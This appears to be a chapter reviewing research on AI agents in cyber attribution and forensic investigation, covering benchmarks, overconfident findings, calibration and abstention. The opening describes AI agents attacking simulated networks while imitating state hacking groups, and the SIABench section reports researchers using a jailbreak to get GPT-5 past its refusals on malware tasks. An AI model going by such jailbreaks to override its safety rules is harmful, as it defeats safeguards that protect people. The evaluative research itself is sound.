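The GRU officers spent months preparing to forge Lazarus's traces, according to the indictment. AI agents might make imitation require less work. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the published ATT&CK profiles of five known groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and had them attack simulated networks. When the agents got deep into a network, between 55 and 80% of the techniques they used also appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating, a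 share called precision. *Synthetic APTs* concludes that individuals can now operate like well-known state groups, and that attribution based on techniques is therefore seriously undermined.

No analyst in the experiment tried to identify who was responsible from the records of the attacks, so the claim that the agents could plausibly pass for the real groups remains a prediction. An analyst would also need more than the precision figure. If 55% of the techniques used by an agent posing as Lazarus are in the Lazarus profile, the likelihood ratio still depends on how well those techniques match the other groups' profiles. Many groups scan networks and guess passwords, so an agent with no instructions to imitate anyone might also score fairly well.

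Other results in the paper suggest that the imitation was poor. All the agents began with the same few techniques, whichever group they were supposed to imitate. None used custom malware, encrypted control channels or methods for destroying evidence, which are among the things analysts study most closely. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces were hard to tell apart because they were "too generic".

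A convincing imitation would lead analysts to blame the wrong group. A generic attack would give a careful analyst too little evidence to name anyone, so the analyst should leave it unattributed. The experiment provides better evidence for the second problem, although the paper emphasizes both.

Ten of the paper's 11 authors list a company among their affiliations. They include employees of Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software, and CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. Such companies benefit if customers believe that AI agents can reproduce the behavior of foreign intelligence services. All the attacking agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and nearly all the results came from the same surrounding software, which might explain some of the similarity between the agents. A preliminary check with different software reproduced distinctive behavior for two of the five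 groups.

Experienced analysts could reasonably reject the claim that AI agents will make attribution impossible, on the grounds that serious attribution never relies on techniques alone. Talos also lists the victims, the servers and the malware itself among the things to compare. The charges against the GRU officers relied on much more than techniques. An agent that copies a public profile does not acquire a Moscow server or a history of targeting Russia's opponents.

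In February 2018, companies and journalists publicly linked the Olympic Destroyer attack to three countries within about two weeks, often based on shared code or general resemblance. Most of them had no access to intercepted communications. SecurityWeek argued at the time that without such intelligence it was practically impossible to attribute any cyberattack with complete confidence. Additional kinds of evidence help only if the attacker did not plant them all. Olympic Destroyer's file name, wiping method and header all pointed to Lazarus, but the same forger probably faked all three and could have added a fourth misleading clue by renting a server under a false name.

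Automated attribution may make it harder to conclude that the attacker is unknown. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents read threat reports, search for similar cases and name the attacker. The paper defines the system's output as one member of a set of known groups and a written justification, with no option for an unknown group or insufficient evidence. One agent checks whether the retrieved material is relevant, but if it is not, the system searches the web for more and then names a group. In February 2018, a system built strictly to this design would have had to choose a culprit for Olympic Destroyer and explain the choice, when Talos and Recorded Future had good reason to name nobody.

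## Benchmarks of AI agents on forensic and security investigations

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks measure the accuracy of investigative agents, much as black-box studies measure the accuracy of fingerprint examiners. The fingerprint studies included thousands of comparisons of prints that did not match, but most benchmarks for forensic agents contain only real attacks and questions that have an answer. An agent tested on one of these benchmarks, such as the attribution system AURA, therefore never has good reason to decline to name anyone.

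### Forensic knowledge and forensic work

*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on digital forensics and incident response (DFIR). The first part had 700 multiple-choice questions drawn from certification exams and official documentation, such as which command lists the loaded modules on a Linux system. The researchers asked each question three times and shuffled the options. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 93% of the time and got all three versions right on 89% of the questions. For the small model Mistral-3B, these figures were 56% and 26%, which suggests that it was often guessing.

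The second part had 150 puzzles in log analysis, cryptography and reverse engineering, which the models had to solve without running any code. A correct answer scored one point, a skipped puzzle zero and a wrong answer minus two, so answering raised a model's expected score only if its chance of being right was above two-thirds. GPT-4.1 solved 47 puzzles, skipped none and got 103 wrong. GPT-4o solved 46, skipped 18 and got 86 wrong, so it scored higher despite solving one fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet skipped none and got 132 wrong. A model that skipped every puzzle would have scored zero and beaten all 13 models in the results. Some of the wrong answers were correct solutions in the wrong format, so the counts somewhat overstate how often the models reached a false conclusion.

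For the third part, Cherif and colleagues adapted about 500 tasks from NIST's program for testing forensic tools. The model had to write a Python script that would find a given piece of text in the live and deleted files of a disk image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with five correct scripts, while 309 of its other scripts failed because of syntax errors. Scripts from several models relied on files, folders and software libraries that did not exist, but the researchers did not count how often this happened.

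The paper concluded that the models of early 2025 could not carry out complete forensic investigations. Agents in the 2026 SANS contest have since done so, helped by the ability to run a tool, read the result and try again. The benchmark's scores are therefore out of date, but its penalty for wrong answers is still unusual and useful.

### Agents that investigate recorded attacks

CFA-Bench consists of 20 attacks, staged and recorded in a test network, on services such as Jenkins, Grafana and GitLab. The agent receives a packet capture (a recording of network traffic). It must identify the service under attack, say whether the attack succeeded, and give the CVE number of the vulnerability the attacker used, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software flaws.

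*CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used these recordings to design a better agent and tested it on ten new attacks that used vulnerabilities published in 2025. The agent can search the web and reads packet captures with a program called tshark. In the design that worked best, one model summarizes every connection in the recording, and a second model reads the summaries and looks for a matching vulnerability.

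A benchmark score measures a model and the software around it together. The original CFA-Bench agent, running on GPT-4o, found the right CVE in 14% of runs. CyberSleuth found it in 45% with the same model and in 68% with GPT-5, so more than half of the improvement came from the software. On the ten new attacks, CyberSleuth with GPT-5 identified the service in nine cases, the CVE in eight and the outcome in nine. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a Norwegian test in which four models, including GPT-5-mini, judged the same alerts with and without a structured procedure. The structure accounted for nearly all of the difference between useless and accurate output.

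One failed run in the CyberSleuth paper is a clear case of evidential overreach. The attacker had sent a web server requests containing "../", which can climb out of the folder of public pages and reach private files. The agent's tshark assistant found these requests but could not tell what software the server was running. The agent searched the web for "web service directory traversal vulnerability" and found flaws in Cisco firewalls, Barracuda appliances and WordPress plugins. It picked a Cisco flaw as the most plausible. It then saw that the server's responses contained the private files, and reported a successful attack on a Cisco ASA firewall.

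The server was running Apache. In another run on the same recording, the agent noticed the text "Apache/2.4.49" in the server's replies and named the correct flaw. The evidence in the failed run showed only that somebody had stolen files from a web server of unknown make. Examining the responses was a sensible way to check whether the attack had worked, but stolen files are about equally probable whichever vulnerable product the server was running (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they did little to identify it. Yet the benchmark would have given "unidentified web server" no more credit than "Cisco ASA".

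A simpler version of the agent made the opposite mistake, tending to report that an attack had failed whenever it had not found evidence of success. Since 14 of the 20 attacks had succeeded, its verdicts were slightly worse than chance. Failing to find evidence in a long recording is a poor reason to conclude that the attack failed, but the agent had to choose between success and failure.

Correct answers can also lack support. OpenAI's o3 searched the web in only about half of its runs and often gave a correct CVE number that had not appeared in any search result. Fumero and colleagues attributed this to knowledge from training and described the model as overconfident. The packets may have justified some of those answers, but the score does not distinguish well-supported answers from lucky ones.

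Fumero and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers to rate the agent's reports, and the average ratings for completeness, usefulness and logic were all above 4.2 out of 5. However, the reports covered only four attacks, all of which the agent had investigated successfully, and 12 of the 25 volunteers rated their own forensic expertise as low. The ratings therefore don't show whether the volunteers would have noticed a problem with the Cisco report.

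### Wrong answers and missing answers

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana et al., 2026) tests 11 models on a wider range of work. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 25 incidents with 229 questions, taken from websites that train junior security analysts. The agent works on a Linux machine with tools for examining network traffic, computer memory and suspicious documents, and it can install more. It receives the questions one at a time.

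Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but Claude got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in only five. An early failure often caused several more. For example, an agent that cannot extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic cannot answer questions about what it does. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

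Jajodia and colleagues also recorded how each model failed, which few other benchmarks do. The last column below is calculated from their figures and excludes questions on which a model gave up or used all its turns.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Gave up | Ran out of turns | Share of definite answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 15% | 0.4% | 4% | 16% |
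| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 24% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 19% | 26% | 0.4% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0.4% | 59% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well ahead of GPT-4o in accuracy, but the two models' definite findings were about equally likely to be wrong, because GPT-4o gave up on many of the questions it could not answer. GPT-5 is a much better investigator than GPT-4o, but its failures are harder to notice because it gave up on only one question and answered about 34 wrongly.

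Some of the wrong answers came from shallow reasoning about real data. When asked which address had scanned the network for open ports, weaker models named the one that had sent the most packets, but a busy file server can also do that. Stronger models looked for an address that had tried many different ports, which is what a port scan does.

The researchers tried to avoid leading questions. For example, they changed a question about which address was responsible for a port scan to ask whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, which address was responsible. Security professionals who reviewed the changes mostly thought the new versions were more realistic. But the original exercises came from real or simulated attacks in which the scan had happened, so an agent loses no points by always answering "yes".

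SIABench includes six malware exercises, covering scripts, documents and compiled programs. On the hardest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each answered five of 12 questions. Jajodia and colleagues removed questions that asked for the name of a ransomware family, because they require outside knowledge. This makes the test a fairer measure of reasoning, but an agent cannot lose marks for naming the wrong family. GPT-5 at first refused some of the tasks, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's safety rules. The jailbreak may also have made the model more likely to answer when it was unsure.

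### Cases with no attack

Benchmarks need harmless cases to measure how often an agent reports an attack that never happened. The second part of SIABench has 135 alerts from intrusion-detection software, 55 from attacks and 80 from ordinary traffic. The agent receives the alert and the packet capture and must say whether an attack caused the alert.

| Model | Attacks recognized (of 55) | Harmless alerts called attacks (of 80) |
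|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 34 |

The first two models did well, but real security teams see a much higher proportion of harmless alerts. Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 98 of the real alerts and about 866 of the harmless ones, so only one flagged alert in ten would be real. GPT-5 flagged none of the 80 harmless alerts, but with a sample that small, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, about one flagged alert in five would be real.

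Fumero and colleagues also gave CyberSleuth ten recordings of ordinary web browsing. The agent reported no malicious activity, but in two recordings it flagged a possible brute-force attack, in which somebody tries many passwords to break into an account. The researchers had deliberately typed a few wrong passwords to imitate a forgetful user. They counted the agent's remark as "an accurate observation" because the login failures were real and came in quick succession. That is generous, even though the agent hedged, because the recordings showed failed logins and "brute force" is a claim about what the person was trying to do. Even with no false alarms in ten recordings, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

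### Extracting names from threat reports

Security companies publish long reports on attacks, and analysts would like a model to extract the name of the group responsible, the vulnerabilities it used and how it got in. A mistake in extraction can enter a database and affect later attributions. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) noticed in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that earlier papers claiming high accuracy had tested models on single sentences or short paragraphs. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words.

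The study measured precision, the share of the names a model gives that are right, and recall, the share of the right names that it finds. For the group responsible, both were 87 to 89%. The two figures are identical because each model in effect named one group per report, so it was wrong for 11 to 13% of reports. The models found 87 to 90% of the vulnerabilities the attackers had used, but about three in ten of the vulnerabilities they listed were wrong. Giving the models worked examples improved their results on vulnerabilities but worsened them on group names. In a separate task, the models had to name a group's country of origin from its name and a description, and they were wrong for 22 to 30% of groups.

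The evidence for inconsistency is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers asked the same questions ten times, the confidence intervals for precision and recall in extraction were at most two percentage points wide. The averages therefore varied little, though the answers for individual reports could still have changed between runs.

To measure calibration, Mezzi and colleagues used the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to the words of its answers. They summarized the results as the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

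ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. An agent that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. GPT-4o's error was 0.16 for group names and 0.28 for vulnerabilities. Additional training on similar reports lowered the error for vulnerabilities but raised it to 0.25 for group names. The other two models did not provide the probabilities needed for this test.

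In October 2026, Qian's *From Unreliable to Usable* used the same collection of reports to find out what the errors consist of. The main tests used two inexpensive new models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison. The models found most of the correct names, but their precision was only 3 to 34%. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 vulnerabilities per report when the answer key had at most two. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of about 6%. Qian's scoring was stricter than that of Mezzi and colleagues because it checked every name a model mentioned against a short list of the main ones. This largely explains why Qian's figures look much worse, so they do not show that models declined.

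Very few of the wrong names were inventions. Qian had two other language models classify a sample of 360 extracted names, with a third settling their disagreements, and weighted the results to represent the full output:

| What the extracted name was | Share |
|---|---|
| In the report, but about some other event | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the attack, but missing from the answer key | 19.9% |
| In the answer key | 12.7% |
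| Not in the report at all | 1.2% |

The remaining 0.6% were borderline or had the wrong relationship to the attack. Qian presents the 65.6% as a share of the false positives, but the breakdown includes names that matched the answer key. Without those names, background mentions make up about 75% of the errors.

A typical report on one attack also mentions the group's earlier campaigns and other groups that used the same flaw. The models treated a report's mention of a vulnerability as evidence that the attackers had used it. Checking that every name appears in the source would catch the 1.2% but miss nearly all the other errors, just as the safeguard in the SANS contest stopped fabrication but not overreach. The second row also shows that about a fifth of the extracted names counted as errors only because the answer key was incomplete.

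Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models directly on attribution, using written threat information. GPT-5 linked activity to the right threat actor 89% of the time but attributed campaigns correctly only 71% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, an agent blamed the QakBot malware for suspicious traffic at an Eastern European financial network because the technical indicators looked similar, but the traffic came from IcedID, a different malware family. In another, the agent attributed one incident to two groups, TA577 and TA551, because its sources disagreed.

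Meng and colleagues reported F1 scores for naming malware families and detecting false flags. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R). GPT-5 scored 0.68 on both tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.50 on false flags. A cautious agent that names the family in about half of the cases and is always right would score about 0.68, but so would an agent that finds every correct family and is wrong nearly half the times it names one. These agents would do very different amounts of harm, so F1 alone is little help in judging overreach.

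### Which confidence signals are usable

If a model's confidence reliably separated its good answers from its bad ones, an analyst could check only the doubtful ones. Qian tested several ways of measuring confidence. The simplest, asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, was nearly useless for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and often poor for GLM-5.3-Flash. The models' average stated confidence was above 80%, while between 5% and 32% of their answers were correct.

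Running each extraction five more times and counting how often the same name came back worked better. Qian had set a standard in advance that the 30% of names repeated most often should have a precision at least ten percentage points above the overall figure, and they always met it on the test reports. For example, precision for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's group names rose from 32% to 50%. Counting how often a name appears in the report also helped with groups, since a report usually mentions its main subject many times. It didn't help with attack techniques, which reports tend to describe without using their official names.

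These signals can help an analyst decide what to check first. In a simulation, reviewing the most repeated 20% of vulnerabilities captured 96% of the correct ones. The same method failed for group names, where 11 of the 13 top-ranked names were errors.

Getting the same answer on repeated runs shows that a model reads a text consistently, but not that it reads it correctly. Qian inserted one false sentence into each of 45 reports to test whether the confidence signals would reveal it. When the sentence blamed the attack on another organization, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the claim in 73% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 96%. Both models were about as confident in false vulnerabilities as in real ones.

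A person asked to list what a report says would also list the inserted claim, and could not know it was false without another source, so this part of the experiment is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. A fairer test of the models' reading inserted a description of a fake vulnerability, along with a statement that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still connected the vulnerability to the attack in 27% of reports, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in about 5%. Qian did not run these tests on GPT-6.1-Sol.

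### What an accuracy score leaves out

Grading a whole investigation is harder than checking one answer. Blackard argues that an investigation usually needs more than a static summary of an alert, and the same applies to a test meant to resemble one. No rubric for grading an autonomous forensic investigation existed when SANS Institute held its 2026 contest, so the judges devised their own checks, and several wrote software to test the entries. Most published benchmarks avoid this difficulty because each answer is a name, an address or a number, and the score is the percentage correct.

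Suppose that two agents each investigate 100 intrusions:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right culprit | 60 | 60 |
| Named the wrong culprit | 5 | 40 |
| Named nobody | 35 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Share of accusations that were false | 8% | 40% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs two points | 50 | −20 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the two agents equally, although Agent B accuses eight times as many innocent parties. Such a leaderboard also gives Agent A's developers a reason to make it guess. If Agent A guessed in its 35 open cases and was right in seven, its accuracy would rise to 67%, but its false accusations would rise from five to 33. Under the penalty used by Cherif and colleagues, its score would fall from 50 to 1. No single penalty suits every purpose, since a missed intrusion may harm a hospital more than a false alarm, while in a criminal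 case a false accusation is usually worse. Publishing the full counts lets readers apply their own penalty, as it does with inconclusive findings by firearms examiners.

Giving an agent several tries encourages guessing even more. Many AI benchmarks report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the agent passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that picks at random from ten hacking groups is right 10% of the time on one attempt, but passes 41% of the time with five attempts and 65% with ten. Pass@k is reasonable for programming, where a developer can run all the attempts and keep the one that works, but an investigator has no answer key to show which of five accusations is correct. Cherif and colleagues used a stricter measure alongside ordinary accuracy, requiring the model to solve all three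 versions of a problem. An agent choosing at random among ten options would do this once in 1,000 times.

Fumero and colleagues excluded unsolvable tasks from their benchmark, following published advice on testing agents. This makes sense if the aim is to measure skill, since nobody can solve a case when the decisive log is missing. But real investigators often face such cases, and an agent that faces one should report that it cannot tell what happened. An agent could score 100% on this benchmark without ever having to leave a case open.

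## Experiments that withhold or fabricate evidence

Researchers can alter the evidence to separate supported findings from lucky guesses, both of which count as correct in an accuracy score. If they remove the only record that settles a question and the model still gives a definite answer, that answer is unsupported. They can also add worthless evidence and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer.

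### A citation without its record

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (October 2026), researchers removed one kind of record from the logs of AI agents doing tasks at a simulated bank, such as reading files and sending money. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers had asked each agent to write a short explanation before acting and to list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". They then gave parts of these logs to two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them to trace a value used in each transaction.

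In case rcase-001, the agent opened a bill that contained the payee's account number, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3" as its basis. The investigating model had to determine whether the account number appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those the agent had cited.

The researchers withheld the user's request, so the model could not know whether the number appeared there. The log did include the bill, which shows where the number appeared earlier. To establish what the agent had cited, the model also needed a table linking each label to a record, with a row linking "in-3" to the bill. Without that row, "in-3" could mean the bill, the user's request or some other input.

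Sonnet answered, both with and without the table, that the agent had cited the bill. The answer was correct both times, but the evidence supported it only when Sonnet had the table.

The citation question has an exact definition. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the account number, B the labels the agent listed, and m the table that turns a label into a record. The records the agent cited for the number are

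J = H ∩ { m(b) : b ∈ B }

where ∩ means the records that belong to both sets. In rcase-001, H contains only the bill and B contains only "in-3", so nobody can calculate J without m. In other cases the table makes no difference. If no earlier record contains the value, J is empty whatever the labels mean, and if the agent listed no basis, an investigator can simply report that. Of the 64 cases in the study, 28 needed the table.

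The researchers scored each answer in several ways:

| Score | What counts | rcase-001, no table | rcase-001, with table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the full record | The answer matches the complete log, including parts the model never saw | Yes | Yes |
| Grounded correctness | The answer is exactly what the supplied evidence justifies, which may be an abstention | No | Yes |
| Supported definite finding | A grounded answer that is not an abstention | No | Yes |
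| Justified abstention | A grounded answer that leaves the question open | No | No |
| Unsupported assertion | A definite answer, or a claimed source, that the supplied evidence does not establish | Yes | No |

An answer can lack grounded correctness without making an unsupported claim, for example when a model lists only one of two correct records.

In the 28 cases that needed the table, the two models answered the citation question as follows:

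| Model | Table | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would have missed most of this. Across all 64 cases, restoring the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that agreed with the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number of grounded answers from 26 to 49. For Luna, agreement rose from 43 to 49 and grounded answers from 38 to 49. However, the cases came from only 13 banking tasks. When each task is weighted equally, the table improved grounded correctness by 32 percentage points for Sonnet and 14 for Luna, with a 95% confidence interval for Luna from almost zero to 30.

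Sonnet's guess about the bill was sensible, since the bill was the only earlier record containing the account number and Sonnet's unsupported answers were right 85% of the time across the 28 cases. An investigator could fairly have written that the agent probably meant the bill. Sonnet's mistake was to report the link as established. Luna's unsupported answers were right only 57% of the time, and a reader without the table could not have told the good guesses from the bad ones. The study scored answers only as definite findings or abstentions, so it does not show whether either model would have written "probably" if allowed to.

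Partial evidence seems to have prompted the guesses. In an earlier experiment on the same 64 cases, both models abstained on the citation question every time when they received only the log of tool calls, which did not show what the agent had cited. When the researchers added the agent's explanation and its list of labels, but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28.

A label such as "in-3" might itself lead a model to guess that it means the third input, for instance, so the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless strings. Without the table, Sonnet still made 26 unsupported assertions. Luna's count fell from 21 to 14, but its grounded correctness did not improve when tasks were weighted equally. Each model read each set of evidence only once, so Luna's drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

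Even with a complete table, the models answered the citation question wrong 58 times out of 256 across both kinds of label. In 26 of those answers they included a record that did not belong, and in 21 they abstained although the evidence was sufficient. None of the 58 included a nonexistent record, so a check for fabricated citations would not have caught any of them.

A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels made no errors, and it abstained in all 28 cases when the table was missing. It scored perfectly partly because it applied the same rules that defined the correct answers. But the result does show that the questions required no judgment, so deterministic checks of this kind can serve as a safeguard.

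### Why a second model did not help

Luna made 12 correct guesses without the table, and Sonnet gave the same answer in 11 of them. A reviewer who treated agreement as confirmation would have approved 11 findings with no evidence behind them.

A second opinion works best when people make different mistakes, as the examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study did. Luna and Sonnet tended to make the same mistakes because they had the same incomplete evidence and could both make the same obvious guess. No number of models can establish what "in-3" refers to from evidence that lacks the table.

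Altering the evidence supports a causal conclusion that a benchmark score does not. The study included or removed the table while keeping the tool log, the agent's actions and the question the same. If a model gives the same definite answer without the table, it did not need the table to give that answer. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because a model may also answer differently when it reads identical evidence twice. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs, which this study did not include.

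An artificial gap also can't show how often real investigators lack such a link, because the researchers deleted the table themselves, from the records of one simulated bank. Real gaps may be easier to notice. A missing day in a server log can leave a break in the numbering, and a company's own analyst often knows which logs the company never kept. The experiment had no human investigators for comparison. Both models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the researchers chose Sonnet after seeing Luna's results. The developers of Nautil, an AI investigator, used the same method to train it, by removing the grounds for conclusions.

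### Invented market data

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether useless evidence makes models more willing to answer. Twelve models were asked whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. Aggarwal counted giving any probability as a commitment.

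| What the model saw | Commitments |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The commitment rate rose by 48 points between the bare question and the full panel. The models' stated probabilities hardly changed, with their average distance from 50% going from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

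The low figure for the wrong asset's panel may mean that the models recognized that the data could not answer the question, or only that they noticed the mismatch. Aggarwal therefore ran a separate test on 24 events, using panels with no visible mistake. The replacement figures were real values for the same asset on an earlier date, adjusted to be consistent with one another. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel of genuine data and 37.6% with a full genuine panel. The rate was 38.3% when the full panel's six technical indicators were replaced and 36.8% when every number was replaced. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between the fully replaced and full genuine panels runs from −4.5 to +2.7 points.

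Hardly any individual model was close to those averages. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect, committing 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with a full one, whether genuine or fully invented. Four models never committed, although Aggarwal's software could not read most of the output from one of them. Three others committed nearly every time.

Aggarwal's definition of commitment is also broad. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. A model that puts the chance of a rise at 53% has barely overstated its evidence, and the prompt had allowed it to give its best probabilistic call. The forecasts were still less accurate than answering "50%" every time. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.281, while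 answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.250.

An auditor who compared only average confidence with average outcomes would have found little wrong. The models gave the event an average probability of 49.1%, and it happened in 50.6% of the cases. The auditor would have missed that the panel made the models about eight times as likely to answer. This matters because when an investigator's report names a hacking group with 53% confidence, people may repeat the name without the number. An audit should therefore include questions that the evidence cannot settle and count how often the agent answers them.

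The claim that the models' beliefs stayed the same is less secure. The prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to answer, so the 3-point shift may come from comparing about 31 answers to the bare question with 257 answers to the full panel. That comparison would reveal little about what models believed when they declined to answer.

When told to classify the question before acting, the models correctly called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and answered anyway in only 0.9% of those cases. In further tests, they were 99.9% accurate on questions that a panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above a given value. Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, and it stopped committing on any of the 40 original price questions. But when the response format left no room for reasoning, some trained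 versions could no longer tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

An investigator who lacks evidence should often look for more before giving up. If there was an intrusion, somebody carried it out, and another log might show who. Price forecasting is different, because no search today can reveal next month's price.

### Search results and false confidence

Looking for more evidence can also increase a model's confidence without making its answers correct. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tool, with a prompt to use a tool, and after training to use that tool. They averaged the model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

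| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| General knowledge (HotpotQA) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Running code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Running code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Running code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

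Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A search nearly always returns something, even if irrelevant, and the model may become more confident in its answer because it has searched. Faulty code often produces an error message, so the model can see that something went wrong.

The explanation fits CyberSleuth's mistaken report about a Cisco firewall, a product the agent had picked from web search results. Many forensic tools resemble a search engine more than a code interpreter in this respect. A query for log entries from a certain hour returns whatever was logged then, with no error message if the entries are unrelated to the attack.

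However, the search questions were about general knowledge and the coding questions were about mathematics, so the type of question may account for part of the difference between the tools. The model was also badly overconfident when it ran code, with an average confidence of at least 0.868 in answers that were all wrong. The largest model in the paper had 7 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

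### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Premature closure is the medical term for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA from the United States and AfriMed-QA from African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set and mixed these with the intact questions. One prompt allowed the models to abstain, and a second required them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

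The table gives the percentage of altered questions on which each model still chose an option:

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, cautious prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 | 53 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 | 68 | 47 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 | 73 | 34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 | 74 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 | 82 | 66 |

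On average, the cautious prompt reduced these answers from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also did worse on the intact questions. The other four models lost an average of one percentage point on those, so most models could have abstained more often without doing much worse on the intact questions.

Some of the answers may have been defensible, because exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment, and the second-best option can look reasonable once the best is removed. The experiment still closely resembles the task of an attribution system such as AURA, which picks a culprit from a fixed list of known groups. Even if the real attacker is not on the list, some group on it will resemble the attacker most.

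Handler and colleagues also gave the models open-ended medical questions. When a patient had left out important details and nothing sounded urgent, the models answered without asking for more information in 73 to 96% of cases. When symptoms were urgent, they gave advice without sending the patient for care in only 5 to 36% of cases. Unlike the exam results, these figures depend on an AI judge, GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested and had the lowest overall rate of premature answers on this set. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it but was also one of the models tested.

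In medicine, as in investigations, evidence arrives over time. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,050 published medical cases into sequences of about 26 observations each. After every observation, the model could wait or give a final diagnosis from a list of ten. Three other AI models had marked when the evidence first ruled out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. A correct diagnosis given before that point counts as premature.

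The smallest of the nine models, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but many waited too long or never answered. In a later comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in 11.3% of cases and gave no diagnosis in 59.8%. Turning on extended reasoning raised the share of early answers to between 94.1% and 99.7% in the seven models tested that way, so switching it on for Luna and Sonnet would not necessarily have made them more careful about the missing table.

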